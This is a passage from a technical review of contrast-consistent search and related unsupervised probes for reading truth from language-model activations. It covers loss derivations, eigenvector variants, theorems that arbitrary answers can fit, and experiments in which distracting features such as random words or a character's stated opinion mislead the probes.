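The trivial solution, in which every output is 0.5, can arise if the weights θ shrink to zero or if θ points in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Such directions exist whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions. For the last column, Schouten and Bloem fixed the length of θ at 1 and removed the directions without variation.

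They argue that the confidence term matters because it pulls the probe towards salient directions. A probability gets close to 0 or 1 only if θ · φ̃(x) is far from zero. If θ has a fixed length, it has to point where the activations vary most, towards their first few principal components, to make these dot products large in magnitude.

To check this, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each learned θ lay within the space of the first few principal components of the activations. CRC-TPC instead uses the principal components of the differences within pairs. On IMDb, probes that used only the consistency term had almost none of their length in that space, and adding the confidence term increased the share. Probes that used only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

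This pull improves accuracy partly because contrast pairs are built to make the intended feature prominent, especially at the token that contains the answer. The other reason is a flaw in the consistency term, which measures whether X + Y is small in absolute terms. X and Y are both close to zero along a direction where the activations hardly vary, so their sum is also close to zero, however they are related.

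Suppose one direction gives both halves of a pair a score of 0.01. The halves are on the same side, so the direction is completely inconsistent, but the probabilities are both 0.5025 and the consistency loss is only 0.000025. Another direction gives scores of 1 and −0.9, which are nearly opposite. The probabilities are 0.731 and 0.289, and the loss is about 0.0004, or 16 times as large. Minimizing the consistency term alone would therefore select the first direction over the second.

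Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that a probe should find directions with relative contrast consistency, where X + Y is small compared with X and Y. The confidence term approximates this by penalising directions in which nothing varies. But the approximation is crude, because the term always favours high-variance directions, even when the intended feature is less salient.

### Replacing the loss with an eigenproblem

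Relative consistency can be optimised exactly, without gradient descent. The centred activations of the "Yes" halves form a matrix M+, with one row per pair, and those of the "No" halves form M−. Schouten and Bloem compute the sum C = M+ + M−, which contains what the halves have in common, and the difference D = M+ − M−, which contains what separates them. A good direction has much less variance in C than in the original activations.

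The variation in the original activations is described by S = M+ᵀM+ + M-ᵀM-, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Multiplying out the sum and the difference gives

CᵀC = S + K and DᵀD = S − K, with K = M+ᵀM- + M-ᵀM+

Subtracting S leaves K for the sum and −K for the difference. The unit vector θ that minimises θᵀKθ is therefore the direction that loses the most variance in the sum and gains the most in the difference.

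EleutherAI gives the standard method for solving problems of this form. To find the extremes of θᵀKθ while keeping θᵀθ = 1, subtract λ(θᵀθ − 1) and set the derivative to zero:

2Kθ − 2λθ = 0, so Kθ = λθ

The solutions to this eigenproblem are the eigenvectors of K, the directions that K stretches or flips without rotating. Each eigenvector θ has an eigenvalue λ = θᵀKθ, so the best direction for −K is the one with the largest λ.

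The variance identity shows how this relates to CRC-TPC. θᵀKθ is proportional to 2E[XY], so this method, which Schouten and Bloem call difference-relative contrast (DRC), maximises only the consistency part, −2E[XY]. In the table of trade-offs above it would choose the first direction, where CRC-TPC would choose the last. Scale still matters somewhat, because larger scores also make E[XY] larger. A variant called ratio-relative contrast (RRC) removes this influence by dividing the variance in C by the original variance:

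E[(X + Y)²] / (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = 1 + 2E[XY] / (E[X²] + E[Y²])

The ratio is 0 if the halves are always opposite, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are always equal.

Schouten and Bloem hoped to get the separating direction from C and the translating direction from D. But both matrices lead to the same eigenvectors, so neither version can distinguish the two directions. The eigenproblems do give a result that doesn't depend on a random starting point. The table compares accuracies at the answer token and at the full stop after it.

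| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest / median / highest | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, answer | 86 / 87 / 88% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92 / 92 / 92% | 56% | 93% | 94% |
| Cities, full stop | 98 / 98 / 99% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon, full stop | 92 / 93 / 93% | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 / 93 / 94% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| SNLI, answer | 49 / 86 / 90% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
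| COPA, answer | 51 / 55 / 68% | 54% | 53% | 52% |

DRC and RRC match the accuracy of CCS almost exactly when CCS gives the same accuracy from every starting point, and fall between its lowest and highest results when it varies. On EntailmentBank, CCS scored anywhere from 48% to 94% on the same activations, depending on the starting point. Burns and colleagues keep the run with the lowest loss, which avoids the bad runs only if a low loss goes with high accuracy.

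The full-stop results for number comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews are the best evidence that CCS does more than find the most salient difference. CRC-TPC was close to chance in these cases because the differences varied most along a direction other than truth, but CCS still found truth. Lower-ranked components contained the information. The second classified cities with 97% accuracy and Amazon reviews with 92%, and the fourth classified number comparisons with 94%. So Emmons's conclusion holds for the original experiments, where truth was usually the most salient difference, but not for every choice of token.

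### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

The eigenproblem returns directions ranked by eigenvalue. If the pairs differ in only one feature, and the model represents it along one direction, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues were spread out much more evenly. They were generally more spread out on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. This suggests that the random starting point matters most when the pairs contain several contrasts the probe could find.

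COPA, the dataset of everyday causes and effects, had two prominent eigenvalues. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the strongest scores along the first eigenvector and concluded that it tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for instance, the option that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the option that they were gracious scored −2.3. When the two options had a similar tone, such as a mother picking up her crying baby or the baby crawling to her, both scores were close to zero. They based this interpretation on reading examples, not on a test with sentiment labels.

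The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. The model's activations therefore contained some of the relevant information, and CCS usually missed it because a stronger contrast was present. But Schouten and Bloem needed labels to identify the second direction as the useful one. The eigenvalues can show that the pairs contain more than one contrast, but not which contrast is truth. A single large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that its direction represents truth either, since a dataset in which sentiment was the only strong contrast would also produce one. Having several directions can also be useful, and Schouten and Bloem use them to study how the model represents truth and negation together.

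### How much weight consistency should get

Fry and colleagues offer another way to compare the two ingredients, a loss with an adjustable balance between them. In the notation used here, it is

L(θ) = w E[(X + Y)²] − (1 − w) E[(X − Y)²]

where θ has length 1 and w lies between 0 and 1. The first term penalises pairs whose midpoint is far from zero, and the second rewards pairs whose halves are far apart. Setting w = 0 gives CRC-TPC. Setting w = ½ reduces the loss to 2E[XY], which is what DRC minimises, and w = 1 leaves only absolute consistency.

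The w that produced directions most like those of CCS was at least 0.9 for every model and dataset, so CCS behaves like a method that puts nearly all its weight on consistency. This is compatible with the poor results that Schouten and Bloem got from the consistency term alone. Many directions have midpoints close to zero, including some along which nothing varies, and even a small reward for separation may be enough to rule those out.

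The directions also differ more than we would expect from the accuracies. The best-matching version of the new loss had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS, but the top principal component had only 0.17. Separate CCS runs had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another, and random directions 0.02. CCS and CRC-TPC therefore don't find the same direction, and several quite different directions can be accurate on the same data.

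The better method depends on the activations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, CCS scored 52% and the top principal component 78% with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. With activations from the decoder, CCS scored 98% and the principal component 87%. When Fry and colleagues chose w for accuracy instead of similarity to CCS, average accuracy rose to 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. But choosing w for accuracy requires labels, and the best w was often close to 0 or 1, so no single balance worked well everywhere.

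In a harder test, EleutherAI varied the balance between the confidence and consistency parts of the variance by weighting them separately. It also added terms for agreement between paraphrases and for labels. It trained the probes on easy questions in contexts where a "quirky" model answered truthfully, and tested them on harder questions in contexts where the same model made systematic errors. As described earlier, these models err when the name "Bob" appears.

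On average across all layers, the consistency term made results worse and the variance term improved them. The best settings, which all used variance without consistency, reached an AUROC of 0.648. An equal mix of the two terms, which is CRC-TPC, reached 0.611, and the difference of means reached 0.63. EleutherAI had expected the variance term to be useless because it seemed unprincipled.

All of these effects are small, and EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful. The result also concerns only how to choose the direction, because every probe in the test still scored a question by the difference between the two halves of its contrast pair. EleutherAI reports that taking this difference was often necessary for good performance.

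## Why consistency does not single out truth

The argument for CCS assumes that few features of a language model besides truth are consistent under negation. Two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues undercut this argument. They show that for every possible set of answers to the questions, right or wrong, some probe gives those answers and has as low a loss as any probe for truth.

### Two theorems

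The first theorem is that, for any property h that is either 1 or 0 for each question q, some probe has a loss of zero and answers "Yes" exactly when h(q) = 1. The property can be irrelevant to the answer, such as whether the question begins with "Is", or even the result of a coin flip.

To prove it, set p+ = h(q) and p- = 1 − h(q). Substituting these into the CCS formulas gives

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

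L_confidence = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

p̃(q) = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The second line holds because h is 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is zero. No probe can do better, since both terms are squares and can't be negative. The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for the first word of the question.

| Question | Truth probe: p+, p- | Loss | First-word probe: p+, p- | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
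| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 22+59=237? | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The first-word probe gets two of the four questions wrong, but its loss is the same. The training sets in the original experiments usually had 600 questions. That allows 2^600 possible sets of answers, or about 10^180, and each has a probe with zero loss.

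Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. The second theorem covers these probes. For any probe p and any set of answers g, there is another probe p' that has the same loss as p and gives the answers g.

Where p already gives the desired answer, p' keeps both probabilities. Everywhere else, it replaces p+ with 1 − p+ and p- with 1 − p-. The consistency term becomes [(1 − p+) − p-]², which equals the original [p+ − (1 − p-)]². The confidence term, in the corrected form that Farquhar and colleagues use, depends on the smallest of p+, p-, 1 − p+ and 1 − p-. The replacement only reorders these four numbers, so the term does not change. But p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, so the answer flips unless p̃ is exactly 0.5. Vikrant Varma, who co-wrote the paper, said informally in an interview with Filan (2024) that you can flip the probe's prediction on any question and keep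 the same loss.

So a low loss alone is not evidence that a probe has found truth. But the theorems don't show that CCS will fail. Farquhar and colleagues note that a linear probe may be unable to produce the arbitrary answers, and that training may not find such a probe even if one exists. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation method, and they know of no robust argument that any of these will favour truth.

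### What a linear probe can fit

Restricting the probes to linear ones seems to help at first. The first-word probe has to combine the question's first word with the answer that follows, outputting 1 for "Is … Yes" and "Are … No" and 0 for the other two combinations.

Let a be 1 if the question begins with "Is" and −1 if it begins with "Are", and let b be 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". If the activations contain a and b only as separate features, a linear probe's score has the form αa + βb + c. We need this score to be positive when a and b are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives 2c, so c must be positive. Adding the scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) also gives 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements unless the model also represents the product ab.

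Truth is also a combination of this kind. Whether x+ or x- is true depends on both the question and the answer word, so CCS can work only if the model combines the two. Varma suggests in the interview with Filan that models probably compute many such combinations besides truth. Mean-centring removes b but leaves these combinations, because the average of ab over the "Yes" halves is the average of a, which is zero if both kinds of question are equally common. Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, described in the next section, show that probes sometimes find such combinations.

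A linear probe can also fit arbitrary answers by memorising the training data, even if the model represents no matching feature. Farquhar and colleagues don't work out when this is possible, but a short derivation gives a sufficient condition.

Suppose the 2n activations from n pairs are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any list of 2n scores, some direction θ gives the activations exactly those scores. Mean-centring leaves the scores unchanged if those of the "Yes" halves add up to zero and those of the "No" halves do too. So after centring we can still choose any scores that meet these two conditions.

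Now choose any set of answers in which k questions get "Yes" and the other n − k get "No", with at least one of each. Set c = 0, pick a positive number T, and assign these scores:

| Desired answer | Score of x+ | Score of x- |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | T(n − k) | −T(n − k) |
| "No" | −Tk | Tk |

The scores of the "Yes" halves add up to kT(n − k) − (n − k)Tk = 0, and the scores of the "No" halves also add up to 0, so a suitable θ exists. The two scores in each pair are opposite, so p+ and p- add up to 1 and the consistency term is zero. The smaller probability in each pair is at most σ(−T), so the confidence term shrinks towards zero as T grows. At T = 5 the loss is below 0.00005.

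At least on the training data, mean-centring rules out only the trivial solutions of answering "Yes" to everything or "No" to everything, because scores that all have the same sign cannot add up to zero. Answering "Yes" to every question but one is still possible.

After centring, the activations span 2n − 2 dimensions, so the derivation needs at least that many, which is 1,198 for 600 pairs. GPT-J's activations have more than enough, with 4,096 dimensions, a typical number for models with around 7 billion parameters. UnifiedQA's have 1,024, slightly too few for the guarantee. Fewer dimensions can still be enough, because the probe needs only the right signs, not these exact scores. If the two halves of each pair were exact opposites after centring, 599 dimensions would be enough.

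Training may not reach these solutions, since they can require very large weights. But because they exist, new data is needed to distinguish one set of answers from another, even when the training loss is low. A probe that has memorised coin flips will not predict new ones, whereas a probe for a feature that the model represents should also have a low loss on new pairs. Even then, the feature could be the first word rather than truth.

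Partial memorisation would explain why Roger sometimes found a loss above 0.2 on new questions. Roger trained the probes with weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. Without it, the loss on new questions was much higher and accuracy was somewhat lower.

Burns replied in the comments on Roger's post that the distinction between training and test data is not essential for an unsupervised method, since the questions of interest can always go into the training set. That is true, but if the activations have enough dimensions, any set of answers to those questions can have a low loss, so the loss cannot be used to check them. Burns cares more about accuracy than loss, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

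The theorems and the derivation do not explain why CCS is often much more than 50% accurate on its own training questions. If training resulted in a random choice among the consistent sets of answers, accuracy would be about 50%. Something other than the loss, most likely salience, must favour truth in the cases where CCS does much better.

### Would stricter checks help?

CCS tests only one law of probability, so perhaps more of them would single out truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that they would not. For any statement x and any property P,

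Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

because one event is the negation of the other. If P is "commonly believed", a probe could track whether x is true and commonly believed and still satisfy the consistency condition. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that enforcing all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties, but they think it would not come close to isolating truth.

This example is weaker than it looks because it treats the two halves of a pair differently, while a probe applies the same function to both. Suppose x is true but most people believe the opposite. Then x is not commonly believed and its negation is not true, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" gives both 0, and the loss is 1. CCS would therefore penalise this property on exactly the questions where it differs from truth.

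Another of their examples, "most people believe x", works better because it satisfies the consistency condition whenever a majority believes either x or its negation. Majority opinion can still be incoherent across several related statements, so stricter checks might rule it out. But the beliefs of one coherent person would pass every check of logic and probability, even if many of those beliefs were false.

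Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that CCS outputs are not the model's degrees of belief. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 to the two halves of a pair can lower its loss by giving 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however uncertain the model is. Even accurate outputs need not be the model's beliefs. If your uncle is always wrong about share prices, you can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, even though he doesn't believe them. Following work by Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a pattern in the activations should count as a belief only if, among other things, the model uses it.

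### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both supervised probes and CCS on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. They trained the supervised probes, small neural networks designed by Azaria and Mitchell, on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested these probes on a topic left out of training, and then on negated statements about the same topic, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained new probes whose training data included the original statements about the test topic and negated statements about another topic. The ranges cover three late layers.

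| Test statements | No negated statements in training | Negated statements on another topic in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Companies, negated | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes' accuracy on negated facts was about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that they often classified a statement and its negation the same way, as if the "not" were absent. They must have relied on something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences, perhaps how well the subject and the rest of the sentence fit together. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that training on more negated statements would produce better probes, but doubt it would remove the underlying problem. People can only label statements whose truth is clear, and for those, truth coincides with properties such as "true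 and easy to verify online".

Each contrast pair for CCS consisted of a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". About half of the statements in each group were true. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%, depending on the run.

| Layer (of 60) | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, positive statements | Average output, negated statements |
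|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes classified almost every positive statement as true and almost every negated statement as false. They had learned to detect negation, which mean-centring is supposed to prevent. At layer 52, they had learned some other feature unrelated to truth.

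The type of probe may partly explain the results in the table, which come from a network with a hidden layer of 100 neurons. Mean-centring offers less protection with such a network than with a linear probe, because two groups of activations can have the same average but differ in shape, and a nonlinear probe can use that difference. But linear probes can fail too. The derivation above shows that, with enough dimensions, they can classify all but one of the positive statements as true. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other methods and settings they tried.

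The pairs also differ from those of Burns and colleagues. Unlike a final "Yes" or "No", "doesn't orbit" and "is not flat" may change the activation in different ways, in which case subtracting a single average would not fully remove the effect of negation. Even the supervised probes were barely better than chance on negated statements, so the truth of those statements may be hard to read from these activations by any method. The experiment clearly shows that a low CCS loss can occur with near-chance accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about how CCS performs on question-and-answer pairs.

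### Many accurate directions

When CCS works well, the problem is that many different directions are accurate. Roger studied UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. On some of the easy ones, random linear probes averaged about 75% accuracy.

Burns took this as further evidence that truth is salient, and pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors by a factor of five. Burns also doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues found that random probes averaged 63.9% on a wider selection, which supports that doubt.

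Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, with an especially small drop on UnifiedQA. When Roger trained a single probe on all datasets, removing the first direction lowered accuracy on UnifiedQA from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many "truth-like" directions, and that it might be hard to tell which one represents the model's beliefs.

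Burns disagreed with this conclusion. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many different boundaries will separate them. In an example from the comments, every true statement is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate classifies the statements perfectly, and the coordinates are at right angles to one another, but there is only one feature. So finding many accurate directions doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of truth, or that it has 20 of them. Burns cares about whether the probes give different answers.

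Roger's accuracies limit how much the first two probes can differ. Whenever two probes disagree on a yes-no question, one of them is wrong. Probes with 92% and 91% accuracy therefore disagree on at most 8% + 9% = 17% of questions. To find out whether they represent different concepts, one would have to test them on questions where truth and the rival concepts imply different answers.

In another experiment, Roger removed the difference of means between true and false statements from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Burns read this as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature, and that a small extension of CCS might find its direction. One such extension would sort the statements by CCS's own answers and take the difference of means between the two groups.

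But the experiment can't establish how many features there are. Once true and false statements have the same average activation, logistic regression gains nothing from the activations, whatever they contain. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the gradient of its loss at θ = 0 is proportional to the difference between these averages. If that difference is zero, θ = 0 is the best solution, because the loss is convex. This argument doesn't guarantee the drop for CCS, but Roger measured accuracy against the truth labels. A direction for Alice's opinion would also score about 50% if her opinion were unrelated to truth, so the experiment could not have detected it.

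### Are there few enough candidates to check?

Burns accepts that a model may represent several truth-like features, such as what is true and what a human would say, but hopes there are few enough that researchers can list them all and use a little extra information to pick out the model's own belief. One possible test uses questions that no human can answer. On these questions, a feature for what a human would say should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the knowledge of a more capable model should give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

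The objection that CCS outputs are not degrees of belief weakens this test. The test needs a probe that shows uncertainty when the feature is uncertain, but the CCS loss rewards confidence on every pair. The test also works only if the model's representation of human opinion is uncertain on those questions.

Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that few features are as consistent as the truth. Language models can represent many features, and a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be just as consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect more powerful models to simulate other agents well, so adding consistency conditions may rule out crude distractions but not simulated beliefs.

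This is a prediction, not a count of the features in any real model. Burns could reply that a model is unlikely to represent a particular celebrity's opinion unless the prompt mentions it. The number of candidates might then depend on the prompt. That would make a complete list harder to obtain, but the list for any one setting could be short.

Another argument doesn't depend on simulating other people. In the interview, Filan and Varma discuss an agent that considers what the world would be like if it were wrong about some proposition. To do this well, it has to represent a coherent set of beliefs that includes the opposite of what it believes. If a model represents both that set and its own beliefs, no test of consistency can show which one it holds.

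Varma therefore looks for differences in how a model computes truth rather than in its logical properties. A model might work out what is true in earlier layers and what someone believes in later ones, or it might need fewer steps to work out what is true. It might also represent its own beliefs, but not those of other agents, along a direction. When interviewed in 2024, Varma knew of no established difference of this kind. Varma was more hopeful about combining consistency conditions with labels wherever people know the answer, and adding better labels whenever a probe fails. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested combinations of unsupervised methods with methods that train on easy, labelled questions and generalise to harder ones. The combinations sometimes did better than other approaches, but no technique performed reliably across the study's three challenges.

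## Tests in which probes find something other than truth

The theorems show that a probe with low CCS loss can give any set of answers, but they don't show which of these probes training produces on real activations. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to prompts and checked whether the probes predicted the correct answer or the distracting feature.

The experiments used Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, one of which, T5-FLAN-XXL, Google had trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS, the top principal component, and k-means, which sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters of nearby points. Each method was run from 50 random starting points, and the paper reports every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

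### Random words

The first test used IMDb film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two answers in each pair. Farquhar and colleagues randomly split the pairs into two groups. They added the word "Banana" after both answers in one group and "Shed" after both answers in the other.

All the unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of the original reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. When the extra words were added to the reviews, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and the top principal component and k-means instead predicted which word was at the end. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its 50 probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

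Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so the probes must have used a combination of that word and the answer before it, like the combinations in the previous section.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with other random words and smaller models. With standard mean-centring on Mistral-7B, accuracy on sentiment was 51% for the top principal component and 53% for CCS. A supervised probe reached 94%, so the activations still contained sentiment information that the unsupervised methods missed. Farquhar and colleagues have weaker evidence of this for Chinchilla, because they report their supervised probe's accuracy on its own training data.

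The effect depends on how prominent the distracting word is compared with the answer. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose which of two topics fits a short text, the correct option remained the most prominent difference in Chinchilla's activations and the random word came second. The top principal component and k-means still did well, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models.

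### A stated opinion

The second test replaces "Banana" with a person's opinion, which real datasets often contain. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews and includes the sentence "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It then gives a review, followed by Alice's verdict, which Farquhar and colleagues chose at random. It ends with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

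On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time the CCS runs agreed with one another, and the result was similar at every layer the researchers tried. One statement of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the original T5, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, such as "She is sure you also think it is positive."

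Farquhar and colleagues caution that two explanations fit equally well: the probes may read off the beliefs of a simulated character, or they may only detect whether two words match. When Alice's verdict is "positive", the half that ends in "positive" repeats her word and the other half doesn't. The probes might also track how probable the text is, since everyone in the prompt copies Alice, which makes agreement with her the more likely continuation. The experiment can't separate these three explanations, so it doesn't show that CCS finds simulated beliefs, but under any of them the probes have missed the sentiment of the review.

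Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, the top principal component still classified sentiment with 68% accuracy, compared with 85% for a supervised probe. CCS averaged only 56%, but they report that Alice's opinion influenced only a few of its probes. Most of the other probes must therefore have failed to classify sentiment without tracking Alice's opinion instead. In the five other models they tested, her opinion often influenced the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

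### An implied opinion

The third test avoids the problem of matching words, because Alice states no opinion about the text in question. The prompt shows her choosing the topic of three example texts from DBpedia. She is always right in the default version, but in the modified version she gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, and the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism. A new text follows, and one half of the pair ends with Alice choosing option 1 and the other with her choosing option 2.

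Half of the new texts were about companies. A probe that follows Alice should be right about the other topics and wrong about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set the sign of each probe using only the other topics, because setting it on all the texts could have hidden this pattern.

With the modified prompt on Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's choice rather than the correct option for questions about companies, but they remained fairly accurate on other topics. The top principal component and k-means kept their high accuracy on companies. However, a plot of the activations showed four clusters, which could be split by the correct option or by Alice's choice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think that these methods are vulnerable too, despite their high accuracy.

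Scoring this test is complicated because the last line of the prompt is a claim about what Alice says, not about the topic of the text. If she avoids the word "company", the half of the pair in which she does so is the true one, so a probe that follows her might be tracking the truth of that line. The test shows that CCS can find either of two answers from the same activations, but which one counts as the error depends on what the experimenter wanted to know.

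Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on companies even with the modified prompt. A few were near chance, but none was close to 0%, the accuracy expected of a probe that follows Alice. The table compares the top principal component with the models' own answers.

| Model and method | Companies, default prompt | Companies, modified prompt | Other topics, default prompt | Other topics, modified prompt |
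|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own answers | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, own answers | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2, own answers | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, top principal component | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The modified prompt made the models' own answers about companies mostly wrong, but the top principal component of Mistral-7B's activations still gave the right answers. Burns and colleagues wanted an unsupervised method to do this, and the result is a clearer example than their experiment with absurd answers. However, it covers only one easy task, and labels determined the sign of the direction.

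Laurito and colleagues think model size best explains why the results for Mistral-7B differ from those for Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters. In Mistral-7B, Alice's bias was not a salient feature of the activations. The results for the two T5 models fit this explanation only loosely. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate throughout, but with either prompt, CCS probes on the original T5 mostly learned whether a text was about a company. If size is the explanation, the problem should get worse as models improve at representing other people's views. Two studies of different models are not enough to establish such a trend.

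### Three wordings of one question

Farquhar and colleagues next tested prompts with no added distracting feature. They took questions from TruthfulQA, paired each with a true or false answer and asked whether that answer was true. The default prompt contained nothing else. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

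The unsupervised methods, especially the top principal component and k-means, were less accurate on Chinchilla with the default prompt than with either of the others. The differences were less systematic for T5-FLAN-XXL, and on the original T5 the methods were mostly at chance with every prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such details of the prompt, and that there is no principled way to choose one.

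The instructions are somewhat relevant, though. The question of what happens if you break a mirror has different answers in folklore and in fact, and an instruction to read it literally makes clear which one is wanted. Laurito and colleagues also distrusted TruthfulQA because many of its questions are ambiguous, and their results on it varied too much to support a conclusion. They repeated the test on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes many misconceptions. The table gives average accuracies for Mistral-7B.

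| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Laurito and colleagues think that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge feature itself. But the supervised probe was equally accurate with all three prompts, which suggests that the information was equally available each time. On this simpler explanation, the instructions made truth more salient, so the unsupervised methods were more likely to find it. With those instructions, the top principal component came within two points of the supervised probe. The model's own answers did not improve, so someone who chose the prompt that gave the best answers would have picked the one on which the unsupervised probes did worst.

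### Distracting features in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data closer to real use. Most of these experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. Besides CCS and the top principal component, the methods included "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model labels some examples and then labels more with those labeled examples in its prompt. They also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on labeled examples of simple number comparisons and then applied it to the harder task.

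The first dataset came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each prompt shows a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the method has to tell which is correct. Canavan and colleagues then altered the prompt in one of three ways, in each case favouring one solution at random:

- A professor's answer agrees with one of the solutions.
- One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
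- One solution is in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the unusual punctuation, and within 2 points with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They infer the difference in salience from the drop in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't independently test whether salience causes the drop.

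On a more charitable reading, a probe that follows the professor's answer may partly reflect the model's own judgement. In ordinary text, a professor's answer is evidence about which solution is correct, so a model that can't check the arithmetic might reasonably give it some weight. This can't explain why a probe would pick out bananas, but it could apply to any test in which the distracting feature is an expert's opinion.

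Two datasets contained competing features from the start. In one of them, LIAR, most methods sorted the political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many principal components. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of these statements are true, but the exceptions suggest that its activations contained some relevant information.

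The other dataset, Civil Comments, consists of comments from news sites with labels for several kinds of incivility. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about toxicity, the methods did well. The wording of the question was the only way to specify which concept an unsupervised method should find, and it usually had too little influence.

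### Combining several probes

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, a less salient direction may still be right. So Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading principal components, and set the weights in two ways.

Consensus weighting needs no labels. It adds the directions one at a time, with a weight of 1 if the new direction classifies more than half of the training examples the same way as the current combination, and −1 otherwise. The negative weight keeps directions with opposite signs from cancelling out. The method should work if the directions' errors are unrelated, but if many directions track the same distracting feature, their agreement will reflect that feature instead.

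The second method uses the easy task's labels to weight candidate directions found from the unlabelled data. A direction with an AUROC of A on number comparisons gets a weight proportional to exp((A − 0.5)/0.1), so one with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. Canavan and colleagues also tried training a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss for the hard task and a supervised loss for the easy one.

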